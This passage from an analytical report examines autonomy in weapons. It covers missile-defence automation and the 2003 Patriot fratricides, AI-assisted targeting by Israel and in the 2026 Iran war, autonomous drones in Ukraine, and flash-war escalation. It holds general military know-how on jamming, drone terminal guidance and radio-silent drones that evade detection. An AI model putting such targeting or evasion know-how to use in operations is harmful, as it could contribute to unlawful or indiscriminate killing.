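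The standards also depend on the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether they have met the standard. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, and the Arms Control Association reports that the department's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee proposed giving the office more work.

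Testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a weapon fails in fewer than 1% of its uses. If they run only 100 and see no failures, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3%. That would not settle the state's choice in the version of the worked example where an open-ended agent brought only a small advantage, because the choice there depended on whether p was below 2.5%. A department that tests less can therefore field a dangerous weapon in good faith, without breaking any rule or knowing what risk it has accepted.

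Evidence that the directive has shaped programmes is mostly indirect. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile fits the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but its development began in 2009, three years before the first directive, and its designers could learn from the Navy's experience with the old Tomahawk. The mistaken belief that American policy bans autonomous weapons may have discouraged some projects that would have passed a review. Congressional researchers were still correcting that belief in 2026. Robert Work's claim that Pentagon leaders rejected LOCAAS because it might hit the wrong target supports the same conclusion, but it has the weaknesses already described.

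The better evidence is that the 2012 directive stayed in force under three presidents. It already required weapons to finish their engagements within the time the commander intended. The 2023 revision kept that limit and added the one on area, although no treaty required either and no rival had promised to do the same. If rivalry alone determined policy, the Defense Department should have dropped a limit that might lose it battles rather than add another. The most likely explanation is that the limits do little military harm, because commanders want them anyway and may set them as widely as they like. The limits have not yet been tested in a war in which a wider mandate would clearly have helped.

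## Missile defence and AI targeting: speed as a reason to delegate

For more than forty years, some of the defensive weapons that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review have been able to fire without human approval. Navies and armies accepted this because an incoming missile can leave a crew too little time to decide. Armed forces now also cite speed as a reason to let AI help choose what to attack, although an attacker usually has more control over the pace than a defender does.

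### How many seconds a crew has

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden from radar behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. If the radar and the missile are h₁ and h₂ metres above the water, the radar can detect the missile at about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. That is about 27.5 kilometres for an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres. A missile detected at that distance would hit 92 seconds later if it flew at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and 39 seconds later if it flew at a supersonic 700 metres per second.

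The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to hit the faster missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The missile reaches that point 32 seconds after detection. An interceptor that averages 800 metres per second needs 6 seconds to get there, and the radar might need 10 to confirm that it is tracking a missile. That leaves 16 seconds for a decision. If four missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve every shot, the officer has 4 seconds for each decision.

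Ballistic missiles allow more time, but not much. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives a total flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence. Its range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile in the example crosses in 5 seconds, so in automatic mode it fires at anything approaching the ship fast enough and on a threatening course unless a sailor stops it. It cannot distinguish friendly targets from hostile ones, but its short range limits the damage, as does carrying only enough ammunition for about 20 seconds of firing. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to decoy an Iraqi missile,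 and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles that can fly well over 100 kilometres, so its mistakes can do far more harm than those of a shorter-range system. Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for *Army of None*, explains that crews write rules in advance about which radar tracks the system may fire at, based on features such as speed, altitude and heading. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, it fires at any track that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. The crew can also block all firing with a hardware switch.

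Keeping a human in charge of each shot does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the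 automatic mode. The Army reversed that guidance after crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

All three weapons have bounded missions in the sense used here, even when no human approves the shots. They may fire only at certain kinds of approaching object, within a fixed range, and while the crew leaves the mode on.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path met the computer's criteria. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only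 those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and the airmen had no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed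 the rules of engagement, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The limits in place were too wide to exclude a friendly aircraft.

Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before firing. On 2 April a Patriot radar displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By Hawley's account, its seeker found the jet while searching for the nonexistent missile, but according to Central Command's summary, as described in a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for an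 Iraqi missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Patriot had meanwhile performed well against missiles, its main targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Defense Department, found that the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. But two of Patriot's eleven engagements had hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

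A low error rate can still produce that result when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In an attack by hundreds of missiles with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same error rate would hardly matter. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited such an attack but not the Iraq war, and recommended more operator control.

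After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Air Force controllers now had to authorize each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the restriction did no harm. Commanders gave up speed within days when the victims were their own pilots and the threat was fading. They might have decided differently if missiles had still been falling on crowded bases.

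Human approval did not prevent the first shooting, and the standby rule did not prevent the second. Scharre argues that people are still a valuable fail-safe because they can stop a faulty system before it repeats its mistake. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles, and every other battery with the same software could have had the same fault. Such mistakes are not limited to older equipment or untested crews. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

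Hawley also doubts that a human presence amounts to control. The Army's rules required "positive human control" of its air defences, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and a "warm body" at the console could be enough to meet it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum time for a person to consider each engagement, so that approval does not become a formality. The proposal would exempt defensive systems that have no time to spare and let commanders waive the rule. It would therefore not affect Phalanx, but it would slow down attacks, where a delay of a few seconds is usually acceptable.

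### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that Israel was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli army acknowledged having a database that cross-references intelligence sources, but denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack or that the army used AI to identify militants. It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

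The more serious claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. No independent body has confirmed the numbers. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, conclude more generally that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians.

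Lavender gave people a rating, and the army treated those above a certain threshold as suspects. One officer said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold on days when the list ran short. If so, the campaign resembled an open-ended mandate, because the army had no fixed standard for who counted as a target, even though each strike had a named one. People changed the threshold, and Lavender made this easy because it could produce new names at once.

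### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Defense Department had used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage, phone locations and other data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners click, drag and drop in one program to do in minutes what used to take hours or days.

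There is limited evidence on whether this speed reduces accuracy. Air Force Times cites Defense Department data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system may have improved since. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied its early use in American operations in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

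On the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to KEYT, an American television station, while a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Defense Department investigation had pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. Officials had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Semafor, satellite images showed that the school had since gained new walls and a separate entrance.

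The government has not published its findings. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

Reports disagree about AI's role in the Minab school strike. Semafor's sources blamed people who had relied on outdated information. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the unpublished review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff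 cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that investigation, but its headline goes further than the officials did. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article reports that the UN mission saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

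These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because a database listed it as military, and a person could have approved the strike for the same reason. In that case, the approval would not have been an independent check. The officers who recognized that the 1979 nuclear alarm was false could check the radars directly, and at Minab the equivalent would have been a recent satellite image.

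The time pressure also had a different source. A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because an aircraft was approaching fast. Here the pressure came from a plan to hit a great many targets at once. The building was not going to move, so a planner could have waited for someone to look at it again. There can be good military reasons for such a plan, since Iran could have used any delay to disperse its missiles and fire them. But those reasons apply far more to missile launchers than to a fixed compound that had stood there for years.

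The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public maps. Such a check could have caught the error at Minab, so more AI need not mean fewer limits. Still, nothing suggests that commanders withdrew Maven from combat the way the Air Force had withdrawn Patriot. The people killed at Minab were Iranian civilians, and the war was still going on.

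In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool that uses AI agents to propose targets. The stated aim is not evidence of how well the tool works, and commanders don't have to approve a target within seconds because it was proposed within seconds. But proposals can arrive faster than people can check them. If checking a target properly takes ten minutes and a tool proposes one every thirty seconds, a headquarters needs twenty people checking at all times. With only one, it must either ignore 95% of the proposals or cut each check to thirty seconds.

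Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control as AI takes a greater role in identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Flash wars and circuit breakers

If both sides automate, their systems may also react to each other. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily, drive an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. Two rival swarms close to each other would have to respond within seconds to any sign of attack, since the side that waited might lose its weapons. Neither side could test beforehand how its software would interact with the enemy's. A false alarm could start an exchange of fire before any commander knew of it.

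Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that an automated program had completed a large sale in 20 minutes, when such a sale would normally take hours, and that high-speed trading programs had amplified the fall. Researchers have since disputed how much each cause contributed. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, exchanges triggered them more than 1,000 times.

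Nobody can stop every side in a war at once, as an exchange can stop every trader. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes that armed forces build their own circuit breakers, which would restrict AI systems once fighting passed a set level of intensity. A state that paused alone might be hit while its weapons were idle, and an enemy who learned the threshold could trigger the pause on purpose. A breaker that stopped attacks but left missile defences running would be less risky. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which rivals would share information about their AI systems. That could help officers recognize an accident, though perhaps not within the first few seconds.

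A person can also act as the circuit breaker, as Defense One (2015) argues. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had minutes to think, but a person overseeing two swarms fighting at close quarters would not.

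No flash war has happened, and a market is an imperfect guide to one. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, but deaths in a war would be permanent. But a battle also has limits that electronic trading lacks, because missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of ammunition. The danger also depends on what the weapons are allowed to shoot at. If two ships with Phalanx guns in automatic mode sail past each other, neither gun fires, because nothing is flying towards either ship. For a false alarm to escalate, at least one side needs a weapon that is allowed to attack the enemy's ships, aircraft or launchers in response. Restricting automatic fire to incoming missiles removes most of that risk without slowing the defence down.

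### When speed also removes limits

Missile defence supports the distinction between removing approvals and removing limits, because the weapons under the greatest time pressure have some of the narrowest missions. Software can check in a tiny fraction of a second whether a target is inside a permitted area, so keeping that limit adds almost no delay.

Removing approvals can still widen a mission in practice. Whoever writes the firing criteria in advance has to allow for threats that nobody will have time to examine, and many people may die if the system misses a real missile. The criteria therefore tend to be broad, like those that matched the Tornado. In an attack, fast targeting can also turn the number of targets into a measure of success. A headquarters that can process a thousand targets a day will look for that many, and if it runs out of good ones, it can lower its standards, as the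 officer said of Lavender.

An enemy who adapts quickly gives commanders a more direct reason to grant an open-ended mandate. If a staff takes six hours to approve a new class of target and the enemy changes its disguises every hour, the approved list will always be out of date. Commanders can partly solve this by approving several responses in advance, each with its own conditions, as American presidents did for nuclear retaliation, but that does not help against a move that nobody foresaw. Speed favours letting an agent choose new objectives only in that case, and even then the commander can limit the area it operates in and set a time when it must stop.

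People who approve strikes also enforce unwritten limits. Scharre recounts an American attack on a suspected radar in Serbia in April 1999. An F-15E crew launched a bomb at coordinates from headquarters and steered it using the image from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the image sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A machine could have steered the bomb away faster, but only if someone had instructed it beforehand to avoid churches and it could recognize one from the air.

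## Drones in Ukraine and other recent wars

The F-15E crew over Serbia could spare the church because they received a picture from the bomb and could steer it until the last seconds. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose both the picture and control before impact because the enemy jams their radio signals. An obvious solution is to let the drone continue without its pilot, so the war is a good test of whether battlefield autonomy stays within bounded missions.

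### How jamming cuts the link

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from a camera on the nose. The pilot's commands and the drone's video both travel by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies to drown out one signal or the other.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target gains the advantage as the drone approaches. For example, if a pilot and a jammer are 10 kilometres apart and transmit with equal power, a drone flying from the pilot to the jammer receives both equally strongly at the halfway point. At 500 metres from the jammer, the noise is about 360 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The drone also has to descend to attack, and a hill or a building may then block the signal even if nobody is jamming it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500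 metres take 18 seconds.

Both armies have found ways to keep the pilot in control for those seconds. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a growing number of drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which jammers cannot affect. Over longer distances Russia uses mesh radios, which pass a signal from one drone to the next. It turned to them after SpaceX blocked its unauthorized Starlink terminals in February. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes a September strike on a business centre in Kyiv. A jet-powered Geran-5 drone hit the building while a second drone, circling at nearly three kilometres, relayed the control signal and filmed the attack. Russia's effort to keep this link suggests it thinks its drones perform better with pilots.

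### An attack with last-stage guidance

Terminal guidance lets software finish an attack on a target that the pilot has already chosen. The table shows who or what sets each limit in a hypothetical but typical attack on a truck.

| Stage | What happens | Limit | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | An officer assigns a stretch of road and tells the pilot to look for supply trucks | Objective and area | Officer |
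| Flight out | The pilot searches the road for up to 20 minutes | Time | Battery |
| Choice | The software draws boxes around vehicles, and the pilot selects one | Target | Pilot |
| Lock | The software follows the truck from one video frame to the next | Target | Software, keeping to the pilot's choice |
| Final approach | Jamming cuts the link, and the drone steers itself | No recall from here on | Jammer |
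| Impact | The warhead explodes | Means and stopping condition | A single warhead |

Control can fail during the final approach. The software may lose track of the target truck in smoke and lock on to a car beside it, or the driver may climb out with raised hands, and the pilot cannot intervene in either case. But the final approach lasts only seconds, and the drone carries one small warhead.

Last-stage guidance has lowered the cost of getting a drone to its target. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. The strikes were still imprecise, and drones that reached their target did not always destroy it. A unit that once needed five to ten drones to get one to its target now needs one or two.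 The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. Assuming the drone itself costs $500, each arrival costs $2,500 to $5,000 without the module and $1,000 to $1,150 with it.

The number of drones with such guidance is harder to determine. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones, roughly 0.5% of the nearly two million it produced. The share has clearly grown since. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere", and Steckler writes that many FPV drones now have some AI, but neither gives a percentage. AI also helps guide interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* credits these interceptors with nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills and success rates of up to 95%.

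If the CSIS figures are roughly right, most of the gain against jamming came from a change that still lets the pilot choose the target. When three in four drones already reach their targets, software that also chooses the target can add little to that rate. Its main advantages are that it requires fewer pilots and lets drones attack things no pilot has seen and fly without transmitting.

### Drones that choose their own targets

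In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, and it carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. The wreckage shows what the drone was equipped to do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a V2U chose a target without help.

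The evidence is better for the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, gives Ukrainian specialists' reasons for thinking these drones were fully autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. A Jetson Orin computer from the wreckage was unencrypted, so the specialists could read which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. This evidence still comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs.

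The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that an operator had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. The software's task was to recognize propane tanks there and pick one, but it failed to steer around a neighbouring building and the drone exploded short of the tanks. This control failure was a small part of what went wrong. A person had aimed the drone at a civilian business, where a successful hit might have killed more people. The mission was limited in place, time and type of target, but such limits protect civilians only if the person who sets them wants to protect civilians.

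Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) had reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that such drones might evade early warning by ordinary drone detectors. Many of those detectors work by picking up radio signals, which a drone with no radio does not emit. Here a military advantage did remove a limit, since the lack of a radio makes the drone both hard to detect and impossible to recall.

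Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a 2024 trial in which ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video or communications link. According to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), they had instructions to destroy anything in a given area. People later flew other drones over the site and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck.

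That order limited the area but not the targets, so a medic, a prisoner or a farmer there would have been as much a target as a tank. No other weapon in this war is known to have come as close to an open-ended mandate, and the result was modest. The only evidence for the trial is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, so Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places it near Chasiv Yar, adds the caveat "if confirmed". His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. But Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea.

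Such drones were still the exception in late 2026. Meduza writes that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has chosen. On 10 August, Steckler wrote that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one pilot, but the evidence from Zaporizhzhia, published two weeks later, contradicts this. It may also be hard to separate drones that need a pilot from those that don't. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a company of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which can pick out a specific target from a database and complete the attack with or without a pilot.

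Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, have made less progress than their publicity suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer, usually with about three drones. The software let the drones coordinate when each would strike, but people still approved the target. The head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Drones that coordinate by radio also lose the protection that the Molniya gets from radio silence, and an enemy can jam the links between them.

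### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

New Scientist's claim of a first competes with one from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting there a year earlier, when forces of the government in Tripoli pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and newspapers reported that a robot had hunted people down for the first time.

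The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do but did not identify anyone whom one had attacked without an operator. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomy but later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so after the headlines. Nobody has published an analysis of wreckage or software, or an eyewitness account, that would settle the question, so an autonomous attack in Libya remains possible but unproven. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because investigators could examine the drones.

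In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones and Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, a successor to the radar-hunting Harpy. The Harop can home in on a radar by itself, or an operator can watch through its camera, choose the target and call off the attack. Azerbaijan released many videos of strikes on vehicles, trenches and air defences, which show that operators were receiving pictures and could choose the target. Some Harops may have attacked radars on their own, but the war is poor evidence that armies had begun to let weapons choose their own targets. An army has less reason to do so when its video links work, and Azerbaijan's remotely piloted Turkish drones did much of the damage.

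Differing definitions add to the confusion. Philip Breedlove, a retired American general, told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that there were no truly autonomous weapons, only weapons that people launch into "human-designated areas" to kill targets that the weapons recognize by themselves. Those would be autonomous weapons under the Defense Department's definition. Breedlove was describing highly autonomous weapons on bounded missions, and his description fits the Molniya well.

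### Obstacles to wider use

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of obstacle to autonomous drones in the American armed forces: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. The technical obstacles also apply to Russia and Ukraine. A cheap drone can carry only a small computer and battery, and the best object-recognition models that run on such hardware perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Software has trouble distinguishing a working tank from a wreck or a soldier from a civilian, and both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys to fool it.

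Training data is also scarce. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still needs people to help the cars remotely. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the American company Enabled Intelligence will use this footage to train targeting models. The training should help a drone recognize Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, but it would help much less in a war over Taiwan.

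The other obstacles are worse for the United States. Its Replicator programme aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade munitions that cost about $100,000 each. Steckler quotes a drone manufacturer who says components cost 100 times as much for drones built in America, because the United States restricts Chinese parts in weapons. Commanders may also choose not to use the equipment they receive. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. Captains were once just as reluctant to fire the Tomahawk anti-ship missile.

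Ukraine has removed many of these obstacles under pressure. Testing and approving a drone used to take one or two years and now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This makes sense for a cheap, human-piloted drone, because a failure usually costs its owner a few hundred dollars. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to an L so small that even a high p is acceptable. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the American barriers as well, though some technical and industrial problems would take time to solve regardless of funding. He wants to keep some of the barriers, including testing and human authority over the use of force. Obstacles that shrink in a major war are a weak restraint, because that is when a government would feel the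 greatest need for an open-ended agent.

### Why the limits have held

In 2024 Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security described the autonomy used in Ukraine as "narrowly bounded". Two years later this was still true of most drones, and there are three plausible reasons for it.

Law and doctrine are the weakest explanation. UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. The ban is not very strict, since it leaves room for the tests in Crimea. It may still matter in ordinary units, where a commander who ignored it would have to justify doing so. Little in Russia's conduct in Zaporizhzhia suggests that law restrained it.

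Technical weakness explains more. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which would be odd if software could replace them. Two of the places where automatic target search has appeared also fit this explanation. Russia used it over a Ukrainian city, and Ukraine has tested it in Crimea, far behind Russian lines. In both places, a drone that picks the wrong target will not hit its owner's troops. If concern for civilians were the main restraint, a city would be one of the least likely places to use it. At the front, friendly and enemy soldiers may be a few hundred metres apart and drive similar vehicles, so a drone could hit its own side by mistake. The trial that Kokhanovskyy described did take place at the front, but it involved only ten drones and his company has not repeated it. Ease of recognition may also matter, since targets such as propane tanks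 do not move or hide.

A drone's size also limits the damage it can do. An FPV drone can fly for perhaps 20 minutes and explode once, whatever its instructions. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones had no limit on their targets, but they could cause at most ten explosions, all within minutes. Size is the most reliable of the three limits because it does not depend on software or obedience. But it limits only what each drone can do, not the total damage from the roughly 9,000 that Ukraine launches each day.

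The pilot's choice of target is the first human control that better technology would weaken. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that the last step to full autonomy no longer depends on hardware or software, since affordable civilian computers can already find, classify and attack targets. It adds that even a 25% error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough drones. That is plausible only if the errors do not harm the attacker. If all 9,000 drones Ukraine uses each day chose their own targets and a quarter chose wrongly, they would make 2,250 mistakes a day, and many of those near the front would hit Ukrainians.

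The limit on time would weaken too, as larger aircraft with more fuel replace small ones with batteries. Commanders would then have to specify in writing the time limit that the battery now sets. The limit on area should last longer, because it protects the owner's own soldiers. Steckler reports that friendly fire and radio interference are already common where hundreds of drones share the sky, and more drones would make separate zones more necessary. Better navigation would also make the area limit easier to keep, since a drone that recognizes terrain can determine its position even when satellite signals are jammed.

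None of these drones is known to have had the goal of gaining as much as it could. Ukraine does give its military units a goal of that kind. They earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for new equipment, with no total at which the task is complete. Officers still decide where each crew may fly, and pilots choose most of the targets. If software took over assigning drones to targets, it could be given the points as its objective, and someone would have to decide how many were enough.

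## Cyber operations and intelligence collection

A drone's battery and single warhead limit the damage it can do, whatever its orders, but software that breaks into computers has neither limit. It can copy itself, wait for months and act in a fraction of a second, and its owner can deny having sent it. Much of its work is spying, which has no natural end. If rivalry creates demand for open-ended agents anywhere, it should do so in cyber operations. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 would not restrict such agents, because it does not cover cyber capabilities.

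### The mandates of intelligence services

An intelligence service never finishes learning about a rival, because the rival keeps making new plans. The British Intelligence Services Act of 1994 lets GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, work for national security, for economic well-being and against serious crime, and nobody can complete any of those tasks. A 2011 slide leaked by Edward Snowden listed "Collect it All" among the aims of the US National Security Agency and its partners. An officer who told an AI agent to learn as much as possible about the Chinese navy would be giving it the same kind of open-ended task that the service already has.

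Analysts can't know in advance which detail will matter, so there is always an argument for collecting more, but doing so can yield little. From 2015 to 2019, the NSA spent about $100 million on a programme that gathered records of Americans' phone calls. A US privacy watchdog found that the programme had given the FBI new information only twice and had led to one investigation.

A British warrant for hacking lapses after six months unless a minister renews it and a judge approves the renewal. The law doesn't limit the number of renewals, but someone has to decide each time that the spying is still worthwhile.

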